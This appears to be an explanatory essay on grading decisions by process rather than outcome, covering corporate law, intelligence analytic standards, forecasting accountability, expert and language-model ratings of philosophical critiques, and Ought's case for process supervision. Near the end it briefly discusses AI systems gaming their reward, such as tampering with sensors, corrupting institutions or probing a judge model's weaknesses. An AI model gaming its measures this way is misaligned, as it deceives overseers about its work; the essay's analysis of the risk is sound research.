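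Under the business judgment rule, courts start from a presumption in the directors' favour. Shareholders who sue must show a flaw in how the board decided, such as a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross carelessness in gathering information. If they can't, the court will usually let even a disastrous decision stand. Defenders of the rule usually argue that companies have to take risks, and that directors who had to pay for every failed investment would avoid many good ones. Judges also have no special skill at business, so they are better placed to assess whether a board informed itself properly than whether it made a good business decision.

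In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a company's directors followed a poor process in approving a sale at what looked like a good price. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran Trans Union, negotiated its sale at $55 a share when the market price was $38. Quimbee's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a case summary for law students, says there was no evidence of how he arrived at $55, other than the market price. He then told the board about the buyer for the first time. The law review note *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* says the directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, relying solely on what Van Gorkom told them.

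In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the trial judge found that the directors had been well enough informed for the business judgment rule to protect them. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two, in an opinion by Justice Horsey, and held the directors personally liable for gross negligence.

The 45% premium over the market price didn't clear the directors, because it didn't show what the whole company was worth. If the company was worth $70 a share, then $55 was a bad price, and the directors had done very little to find out its value. The court found the directors at fault because of the board's process, but based damages on the outcome. It told the trial judge to work out the fair value of the shares and to award damages only to the extent that this exceeded $55.

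Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* asks students how directors at other companies probably reacted. One common answer is that boards started paying investment banks for written opinions that a price was fair, although the court had said that the law didn't require them. Such an opinion may give directors information they need, but it also protects directors who barely read it, and a judge reviewing the file may not be able to tell whether they used it or barely read it. In 1986 the Delaware legislature let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, which suggests that lawmakers thought the threat of liability had gone too far.

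### Judging a decision after the result

Most people who review a decision know how it turned out, as Menlove's jury knew that the stack had burned. That exposes them to outcome bias, the tendency to let a result affect one's view of the decision. Baron and Hershey found this bias in the heart case.

That case came from the first of five studies in their paper. Across the studies, a bad result also made students rate the decision-maker as less competent and made them less willing to let that person decide for them. When the decisions were gambles for money, students thought better of a choice if the rejected option would have gone badly. Most of those who were asked said that results shouldn't count, so these students understood the principle.

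Telling a jury to consider only what a prudent man would have done is unlikely to stop the result from influencing its verdict. The business judgment rule gives directors more protection, since a judge who finds nothing wrong with how they reached a decision shouldn't go on to assess the decision itself. The safest method is to grade the reasoning before anyone knows the result. Judges and juries can rarely do this, because people sue after something has gone wrong, but an organisation that reviews forecasts can.

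### What US intelligence analysts have to show

US intelligence agencies review their analysts' reports against written standards of method. Congress required these standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and a mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). According to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007, and the Director approved revised versions in 2015 and 2023.

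ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which tell analysts to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. express and explain their uncertainty
3. separate the intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements
4. analyse alternatives
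5. show why the analysis matters to its readers
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how their judgements have changed since earlier reports, or that they haven't
8. make accurate judgements
9. use visual information where appropriate

A US intelligence analyst who expects a foreign government to fall within a year has to say how good her sources are and what other explanations fit the same events. If her argument depends on the army staying neutral, she must state that assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. She should also name events that would change her mind. If she writes that the government's fall is "likely", she must mean a probability of 55–80%, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives each of its seven levels of likelihood a fixed range. She may also say how confident she is in the basis for her judgement, but in a separate sentence, since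 readers could confuse confidence with likelihood.

The fixed ranges deal with the problem that analysts can use the same phrase to mean very different probabilities. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) describe how Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951. Their answers ranged from odds of 1 to 4 (20%) to odds of 4 to 1 (80%).

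Raters seldom know whether a judgement is accurate when they grade it, even under the eighth standard, which resembles an outcome grade. ODNI explains the standard as making the most accurate judgement possible from the information available, stating it clearly enough to check later, and not avoiding difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Van Gelder (2019) writes in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* that raters mark the other eight standards as poor, fair, good or excellent, but mark accuracy as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". These labels appear to describe how an analyst states a judgement rather than whether it is true.

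Two raters assess each report and can discuss it to reach a consensus, and a third then checks their work. The agencies use the results to improve training. In the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*, Congress also requires an annual report on the breaches of the standards that people have raised with the agencies' ombudsmen.

Critics say that good analysts already worked this way, and that policymakers were mostly to blame for the failures before September 11 and the Iraq war. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) give an example in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. An American official who had met the main source for Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons programme doubted his credibility, but a senior CIA officer replied that the war was going to happen whatever the source had said. A better grade for the analysts' reasoning would have made little difference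 in that case.

### How far raters agree

If two raters give the same report very different marks, at least one of the marks is a poor guide to the report's quality. Researchers measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which usually runs from 0 to 1 and is high when scores differ mainly because the reports differ rather than because the raters do. By one common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and above 0.75 is excellent.

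For their 2018 paper, Marcoci and colleagues had London postgraduates use a simplified version of the rating scale to mark reports on invented intelligence problems. In the first experiment, 41 people had about half an hour to read the scale and no training. Agreement among them was poor, at 0.29, and their marks correlated at only 0.29 with the ratings of people the researchers treated as experts. In the second, 36 new participants first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on marks for a practice report. Agreement rose to 0.61 for the reports with three raters, and the correlation with the experts also rose to 0.61.

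That is encouraging, but the experiments probably overstate the effect of training. The second used 13 reports that the researchers picked because raters had agreed least about them in the first. Agreement was likely to improve somewhat even without training, since part of the earlier disagreement would have been chance. The estimate of agreement is also very imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.89). The experts were members of the research team who knew the problems and their solutions, so agreeing with them isn't the same as recognising good reasoning without knowing the answer.

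A larger study gives a better idea of how many raters a report needs. For *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) recruited 15 people in Melbourne with experience marking essays. After two hours of training, each marked the same 64 reports over four working days without discussing them. The researchers then calculated how reliable the average mark would be for groups of different sizes.

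| Number of raters | Reliability of their average mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The researchers recommend at least three raters. Averaging marks makes them more reliable because one rater's harshness or misreading tends to offset another's leniency. By a standard formula, if a single rater's marks have reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent raters' marks has a reliability of about *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.366, this gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the researchers found.

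Errors that all the raters share don't cancel, however. If every rater gives extra marks for headings, fifteen of them will agree very closely on a score that partly measures headings. One of the raters complained that the scale rewarded reports for "just putting headings and separating information". Others described the exercise as box-ticking, in which a report earned marks for including something regardless of how well it did so. Van Gelder, whose own research group ran these studies, thinks a tired or bored rater is particularly likely to reward form. It is much easier to check that a report has a paragraph on assumptions than to judge whether the analyst has identified them properly, because the rater then has to work out what the assumptions are, which can be as hard as writing the report.

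Making marks more consistent can also make them less useful. The accuracy criterion correlated at only 0.19 with the rest of the scale, and the visual information criterion at only 0.09. When the researchers dropped both, a measure of how well the criteria fit together rose from 0.61 to 0.71. Dropping visual information is easy to defend, since the raters didn't think it mattered much to good reasoning. But accuracy matters in intelligence analysis, so dropping it could make the test worse.

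It is also unclear how to combine the marks into one score. If a reviewer adds them up, a report can contain terrible errors of logic and still score well if it is good at everything else. Van Gelder reports that Mark Burgman suggested using rules instead, for example that no report can be excellent overall unless its logic is excellent. That seems right, although somebody still has to decide which standards are essential.

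### Whether well-rated analysis is more accurate

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman say that ICD 203 assumes that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. They tested the first two assumptions in experiments and left the third for later. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers as saying that the intelligence agencies have placed "a massive institutional bet" on the third.

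One study comes close to testing it. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the forecasts in 41 intelligence reports that had a reputation for high quality with those of a prediction market run inside the US intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade on whether events will happen, and the prices serve as forecasts. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five outside analysts estimated the probabilities the words implied. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was significantly more accurate.

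Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes this. The five analysts had first given their own forecasts on the same questions, and Mandel found these about as accurate as the market's. The probabilities the analysts read into the reports also closely followed their own opinions, so it is doubtful that they represent what the reports meant. The study also had no poorly rated reports to compare with the good ones, so it can't show whether better ratings go with better forecasts.

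Forecasting tournaments provide more direct evidence, because participants often explain their forecasts and the organisers later learn what happened. Karvetski et al. (2026) studied more than 55,000 forecasts with written explanations from a multi-year tournament. They used language models to score each explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning chosen on theoretical grounds. The scores predicted which forecasts and which forecasters were more accurate.

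Human ratings of the explanations predicted accuracy less well. Accuracy stopped rising, or even fell, among the explanations people rated highest, and raters gave too much weight to length. So people may be able to spot poor reasoning but have trouble telling good reasoning from reasoning that only looks thorough. Since the sixty patterns did predict accuracy, the problem seems to lie at least partly with the raters rather than with the idea of grading explanations.

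Following an approved method doesn't always help either. ODNI tells analysts to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias", which Mandel and Tetlock take to mean a set of structured techniques popular in the agencies. In a well-known one, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list the evidence in rows and the hypotheses in columns, then judge how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. Its inventor, Richards Heuer, thought common sense was enough to recommend it without an experiment.

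But "consistent" is ambiguous. One analyst may judge how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. These can be very different. Nearly every spy may own a radio, for example, but very few radio owners are spies. Mandel and Tetlock also report an experiment in which analysts trained in the method and told to use it did worse in one respect than analysts left to reason as they liked. The trained analysts were more likely to give an event one probability and then give its parts probabilities that added up to a different total. A rater checking whether analysts used the recommended technique would still have marked the trained group higher.

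The wider evidence for such techniques is thin. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman cite Stephen Coulthart's review of twelve techniques. He found that researchers had studied only six, that only three had credible studies behind them, and that only one consistently worked in experiments.

### Making people answer for their process

These studies mostly use grades as measures. Psychologists have also studied what happens when people know they will have to justify their process or their results.

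*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared the effects of holding people accountable for their method and for their results in experiments on probability judgements. People who expected to justify how they had reached their judgements were better calibrated, meaning that events they considered 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. People who expected to be assessed on their results showed no such benefit. A common explanation is that having to explain a method makes people think about it, while worrying about results adds stress without helping them work out what to do differently.

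This advantage seems to depend on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found it in three studies where people could reach a good answer by weighing each clue separately and adding up the results. It disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. In those tasks, people did better by comparing the whole case with cases they remembered, and having to justify their process didn't improve these comparisons. A good chess player may similarly recognise a strong position without being able to explain step by step why it is strong.

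The largest experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their thinking, both or neither. Forecasters who were accountable for something did better than those who weren't. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for the quality of their thinking, and the gap widened over time.

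Forecasters held accountable for their process shared their knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of people who read what they wrote. Those held accountable for both process and outcomes were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem. In a short laboratory task, someone under pressure to be right has little chance to learn which methods work. Over ten months, forecasters see events resolve and can drop methods that don't work, including ones their process guidelines recommend. I think this is the most likely reason the gap grew, although the experiments differed in other ways too. If so, outcome accountability would lose much of its benefit on questions about ethics or the year 2100, because nobody finds out which methods failed.

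Grading people on their process can also make them defensive. The Melbourne raters noticed that an analyst who stated a probability with no explanation could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks, so an analyst who understands this will explain less. Marcoci and colleagues worry that such marking encourages conservative work from people who may already feel pressure to agree with a preferred story.

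Mandel and Tetlock similarly point out that analysts hear repeated warnings about overconfidence in training and hardly any about underconfidence, so the safe response is to hedge. But if the evidence supports a 75% chance and the analyst writes "roughly even chance", the hedge adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the expected Brier penalty. The careless forecaster who said 95% when the true chance was 70% adds the same amount, but a reviewer looking for overconfidence will notice only that forecaster's error.

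Some evidence suggests that analysts hedge too much. Mandel and Tetlock cite studies that found underconfidence in real strategic forecasts, and report that moving such forecasts closer to 0% or 100% improved their calibration. But nobody has shown that process standards caused the hedging. The Melbourne study collected complaints from raters and didn't observe how analysts write when their own reports are under review. An agency could test this by telling a random half of its analysts that reviewers will grade their next reports by ICD 203, and secretly having the other half's reports graded too. It could then compare the two groups' grades and, once the events resolve, the accuracy of their forecasts.

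## Rating arguments when the conclusion cannot be checked

An intelligence agency can wait to see whether its best-rated reports turn out to be right, but an argument in ethics can't be checked this way because its conclusion is never confirmed or refuted. Cooper and colleagues suggest rating the arguments rather than the conclusions. They think people disagree much less about arguments than about conclusions, especially when they see an argument in context, alongside the theory it attacks and the objections its defender has already answered.

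Their example is utilitarianism. Alice argues that it is the best moral theory, and Bob is looking for an objection. He could say that consequences aren't all that matters, since most people think there are cases where it is wrong to kill one person even to save five. Or he could say that utilitarianism struggles if the universe contains infinite welfare, because adding to an infinite total doesn't make it larger. Two readers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the one about consequences is more central, and that the one about infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant if Alice said she was only discussing finite cases.

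Cooper and colleagues admit they can't give much theoretical support for this claim. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few big debates, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence is fair, although textbooks also teach students which arguments are famous.

They also claim that rating arguments helps people reach conclusions, but this claim has less support. People do weigh arguments when deciding what to believe, but every serious moral theory faces strong objections. Alice can therefore learn from a high rating that Bob's argument against utilitarianism is strong and still not know whether to give up the theory.

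### What the raters score

The dataset consists of claims or arguments, called "positions", and critiques of them. The version in the paper has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on topics such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The team took most of the positions from books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all 951 critiques, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. A short critique takes about five to fifteen minutes to rate.

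Each critique gets seven scores from 0 to 1:

- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument
- single issue: whether the critique keeps to one objection
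- overall: how good the critique is, all things considered

Centrality and strength work like changes in probability. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Disproving X would lower this to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 1/6, the share of Z's probability that the critique removes.

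The team relies on this product because raters often can't separate its parts. For example, a critic might show that a voting system fails some criterion and wrongly call the criterion essential. Raters may treat this as a strong attack on a minor claim (that the system meets the criterion) or as a weak attack on a major one (that the system is good), but the product is low either way.

To get the overall score, the rater starts with the product and adjusts it for insight, errors and padding. A perfect refutation may get only 0.5 if it is unclear, long-winded and full of mistakes.

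The rater gives no credit for some points in a critique. For example, saying that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind isn't physical, doesn't strengthen a critique of dualism. A point also gets no credit if it is so obvious that anyone who held the position must have allowed for it, such as that a policy might have some downsides. The team calls such points "priced in". If a position is ambiguous, the rater gives most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

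### Two critiques that look alike

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion, or that you can't get an "ought" from an "is". One position in the dataset claims to do exactly that:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. On this view, both premises are factual, since premise 1 is about what someone believes and premise 2 is about whether her beliefs are true.

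According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another, premise 2 is the moral one. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same raters gave this second critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

The two critiques begin with the same sentence, and both get full marks for centrality because the argument would fail if either critique succeeded. But only the critique of premise 2 succeeds. A historian can write that the Romans thought slavery was permissible without making any moral claim, and premise 1 is the same kind of report about a belief. Premise 2 is the further claim that her beliefs about right and wrong are correct.

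Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, gave the critique of premise 1 a score of 0.9 and wrote that the premise "smuggles in" moral content through the belief. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. The critique resembles a familiar and often correct objection, so a judge can easily approve it without checking whether that objection applies here.

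### Measuring a judge's errors

To test a model as a judge, Cooper and colleagues look at how it orders critiques of the same position. Suppose a human rated one critique *a* and another *b*, where *a* is higher. The model's loss depends on the order it gives them:

| The model's order | Loss |
|---|---|
| Same as the human's | 0 |
| A tie | (*a* − *b*)/2 |
| Reversed | *a* − *b* |

One rater gave the Aunt Dahlia critique of premise 1 a rating of 0.00 and the other critique 0.95. A judge who prefers the critique of premise 1 gets a loss of 0.95, and a judge who rates the two equally gets 0.475. Reversing two critiques that the human rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, which seems right because such a small difference may be noise. The team averages the losses over the pairs for each position, and then over positions.

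This ranking error ignores how high the scores are. Opus 4's mistaken 0.9 would not add to the error if Opus 4 gave the critique of premise 2 a score of 0.95. The team therefore also uses a second measure that compares the scores themselves. Half of its weight goes to the overall score, a fifth to centrality times strength, and the rest to the other four scores. For Opus 4's rating of the critique of premise 1, compared with Cooper's, the error is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The last term comes from correctness, for which Opus 4 gave full marks and Cooper gave none.

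The team wrote the paper in September 2025, though they posted it only in July 2026, so it covers models that newer ones have since replaced. Their ranking errors against Cooper's ratings included:

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

A judge who scores at random gets about half the pairs wrong, so a judge who reversed every pair would have the maximum error, about 0.35. GPT-5's error was a little under a quarter of that.

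Newer and larger models generally did better, but a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to philosophy.

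A judge could also do well on this dataset partly by recognising the author's style, because models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques and long critiques by team members are almost always strong. Raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Many positions have only one critique, or only bad ones, so they are of little use for testing whether a judge can order critiques correctly.

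The dataset, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), has kept growing. Anthropic reports 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 2,140 expert ratings. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used the dataset to check whether training models to avoid risk had damaged their conceptual reasoning, and found little change.

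### How far the raters agree

Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques. On the second measure, his ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. A colleague's ratings therefore matched her judgement better than the best model's did, but the difference wasn't very large.

Four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours over two meetings. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument, not just because others disagreed. The team then compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone's final ratings.

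| Ratings | Difference from the final average |
|---|---|
| Human raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Human raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The final average includes each rater's own scores but not GPT-5's, so the human figures look somewhat better than they would against an independent standard.

Most of the large early disagreements arose because raters had understood a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critique. After discussion, nearly all of these disagreements had shrunk to at most 0.3 between any two raters. That is still large compared with the typical difference between two critiques of the same position, which the error of a random judge implies is about 0.35. Two raters who are 0.3 apart could therefore disagree about which critique is better.

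Three disagreements stayed larger than that. In one, the position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, largely because they differed in how compelling they found the comparison.

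In another example, the position is that the state should relocate households until every district matches the country's ethnic mix. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposed such a policy would already have taken that objection into account.

Cooper and colleagues think cases like this support their claim that context makes arguments easier to rate. If the position had included its author's view on the right to choose a home, the raters would have known whether the critique added anything. This is plausible, but they infer it from the disagreements. A direct test would have people rate the same critiques with and without the extra context.

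### Training a judge on the ratings

Expert raters are slow, so the team wants models that can rate the arguments instead. In a 2026 follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, they trained a fairly small language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the experts' overall scores.

The experts had mostly given numbers without explanations, so the model had little written reasoning to imitate. The team instead asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and calculated its rating as the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. For example, if the model gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, its rating of the critique was 7.5.

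Training moved the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's score. If the team had trained only the model's average score to match the expert's, the model could have learned to give a middling score by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest. The curve also reflects the experts' uncertainty, since training penalises a near miss much less than a large error.

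The team divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways. The trained judge had a lower ranking error than the original on all five. On average it closed about half the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model. On one division, the team also tried training for longer, and tested the judge on Mandarin translations as well:

| Qwen judge | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
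|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 passes through the data | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

In a separate small test, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0501 when it reasoned in writing first and 0.0651 when it didn't. The untrained Qwen model's error was slightly different in that test, at 0.1082, so the two sets of figures probably come from different critiques and aren't directly comparable. They therefore don't show that the small model has almost caught up with Opus 4.8.

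Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. Before training, the Qwen model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the 100 such a high score.

The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. But the gap could have appeared even if style had no effect, because the team had picked some of the model-written critiques for being overrated by other judge models or for dividing them. The untrained model also scored the worthless critiques written by people far too high, at 0.62 on average, compared with 0.72 for the model-written ones.

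The trained judge might have learned only to mark down the way models write, so the team tested it on reworded critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model. The Mandarin results were less clear, since after three training passes the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions. The team suspects they stopped training too early, but the longer run is only weak evidence for this because it used a division on which three passes had already helped.

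The rewording test makes it unlikely that the judge only memorised phrases from its training data. But the judge could still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as a critique's length or whether it singles out a particular premise. More pairs like the Aunt Dahlia critiques would make a harder test, because the poor critique in that pair also singles out a premise, and a judge has to follow the argument to see that it is the wrong one. The team hopes to eventually use such judges to train models to reason better, and expects those models to look for weaknesses in the judge.

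### Checks taken from a discipline's own methods

A rating measures how good an argument is, but doesn't show what its author assumed before starting. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that makes those assumptions visible. If someone asks a chatbot whether we should fear death, it may answer a different question without saying so, such as whether fearing death is useful. Their system instead presents a tree of choices. The user first chooses an approach, such as analysing what "fear" and "death" mean or starting from the experience of facing death, then makes further choices until they reach an answer. They can go back and choose differently at any point. On average, a philosophy tree has 60 decisions and 140 answers.

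A judge model checks six things about each decision:

- that each step has a clear result
- that a step assumes no more than the user agreed to
- that the options really differ
- that no option contradicts an earlier choice
- that no reasonable option is missing
- that the question follows naturally from the ones before it

In the missing-option check, the judge model tries to generate a reasonable alternative that isn't on the list. If it succeeds, another program adds the alternative to the tree.

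What counts as a reasonable option depends on the subject, so Ye and colleagues adjusted the system with help from a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, one for each of the three subjects it covers. The checks then matched the expert's verdict on 91% of new test cases. Each subject had only one expert, so this figure measures agreement with that person, not with philosophers in general. Ye and colleagues accept this and say that the checks "do not certify" a tree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also writes the trees as well as checking them, so it may miss the same options when checking that it missed when writing.

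Five students tried the philosophy version. Each wrote a short essay after using ChatGPT, explored a tree on the same question, and then revised the essay. One reversed their answer, one restructured the essay, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions at the end. Nobody graded the essays independently, so we can't tell whether the revisions improved them. Everyone also used the tree second, so another twenty minutes with ChatGPT might have had the same effect.

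Showing the choices, unlike giving a score, lets a reader who disagrees with the professor see which choices they disagree on. The checks still depend on a discipline's standards being sound. The diligent crank's community could supply an expert on number patterns, and a well-organised tree of worthless forecasts would pass checks adjusted to that expert.

### Scores for admitting ignorance

Another approach is to grade how honestly reasoners deal with the limits of their knowledge. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that trust in AI systems should rest partly on "epistemically virtuous behaviors" that people can verify. Admitting ignorance is an obvious candidate for such a behavior.

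Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, tested it with 3,000 questions that models should struggle to answer. Some ask about invented people and places, some about events after the model's training data ends, and some about very obscure facts. Others ask for a figure that the researchers have removed from a document. A model's total combines three scores:

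| Score | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | How often the model declines to answer or hedges | 0.30 |
| Avoiding falsehood | How often it avoids stating something false without qualification | 0.45 |
| Calibration | How well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives a plain answer | 0.25 |

The totals for 14 models ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. When the researchers restored the missing figures to the documents, the models answered correctly 99.2% of the time, so they weren't just refusing all of these questions.

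Models that often declined to answer weren't necessarily well calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint score (0.86) but only 0.58 for calibration. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest restraint score (0.28) and the second-best calibration (0.63).

The scores are also rough. A program used fixed rules to sort the responses into refusals, hedges, and right or wrong plain answers. It agreed only modestly with human coders, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 between two human coders working separately.

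This method works because Şenol and colleagues know which places are invented and which figures are missing. On a moral question, nobody can calculate the scores for calibration or avoiding falsehood, so only the restraint score is left. But a model can get full marks for restraint by answering every question with "philosophers disagree", and such a model would be useless to Alice and Bob.

A model that acknowledges one kind of ignorance may not acknowledge another. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth of the fourteen models on questions about invented things but first on questions about missing figures. Fourteen models are too few to establish how closely the two are related, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that flags an invented town as unfamiliar will also flag its own moral argument as weak.

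### Whether the raters just share a taste

The raters of conceptual arguments may agree because they have similar taste. Four of the six wrote the paper and the rubric. People who learned to argue in the same circles tend to admire the same kinds of argument, whether or not these lead towards the truth. Eight hours of discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct oversights. And since the team measured the models' ranking errors against Emery Cooper's ratings, a low error mainly shows that a judge model can predict her opinions.

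The rubric also reflects a particular way of doing philosophy. It gives no credit for appeals to authority, whereas a lawyer or a theologian may treat earlier authorities' decisions as real reasons. Raters must also read texts fairly literally, which favours precise objections over suggestive ones that might change how a reader sees the whole subject.

Cooper and colleagues' best answer is that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about an argument for it. They describe a critique whose strength raters largely agreed on, even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. If people simply gave high marks to arguments for their own side, their scores for this critique should have differed widely. Differences of interpretation also caused much more disagreement than differences of intuition. The team claims only that rating arguments makes judgements much less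 subjective, and accepts that other raters might have produced different results.

This answers the charge of favouritism well, though more than one example would make it stronger. It is less convincing against the charge of shared taste, since two philosophers can disagree about free will and still have learned the same idea of a good argument from the same teachers. The team could test this by asking lawyers, theologians and philosophers from other traditions to rate the same 52 critiques without discussion. If these groups agreed with the original raters about as well as the original raters initially agreed with one another, shared training would be a poor explanation for the agreement.

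Some ratings are easier to defend than others. If someone prefers the critique of premise 1 in the Aunt Dahlia case, we can point to the historian who reports Roman beliefs about slavery. Whatever style of philosophy they admire, they will probably accept that reporting a belief isn't endorsing it. A stubborn defender of the original argument could still say that premise 2 is a factual claim about how reliable Aunt Dahlia is. That might cast doubt on the full marks for the critique of premise 2, but it wouldn't make the critique of premise 1 any stronger.

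We can't settle the case of the missing legs this way. If one rater sees nothing odd in calling only the government's victim unfree, the others can't point to anything that rater has overlooked. The average of the four scores roughly measures how compelling these four people find the comparison, and a different four might find it much less compelling.

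## Rewarding reasoning steps when training AI systems

To train a model to reason better, a developer has to reward something, but a question like the one about the missing legs has no correct answer to reward. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun presented Ought's argument for rewarding the reasoning instead.

### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a spectrum of training methods. At one end, developers train a whole system to produce the best final results and ignore what its parts do. At the other, they split the task into steps that people understand, and they supervise each step. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. An assistant could make the question precise, search for papers, discard studies that are unreliable or about very different patients, and summarise the rest. A person can check each step without knowing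 whether the supplements work.

Process supervision can therefore be used for tasks where nobody can collect results in time. Developers can easily collect results on whether a system keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation. If developers can train only on results, AI systems will probably get good at persuasion long before they can work out the long-term effects of a vaccine.

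Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect process supervision to be safer. Any result that a developer can measure is a stand-in for what the developer wants. They expect a capable system to eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt an institution if that raises the measurement more easily than doing the job well. A system has less incentive to cheat in this way if each of its parts does a job that people understand and nobody trains the whole system for a measured result.

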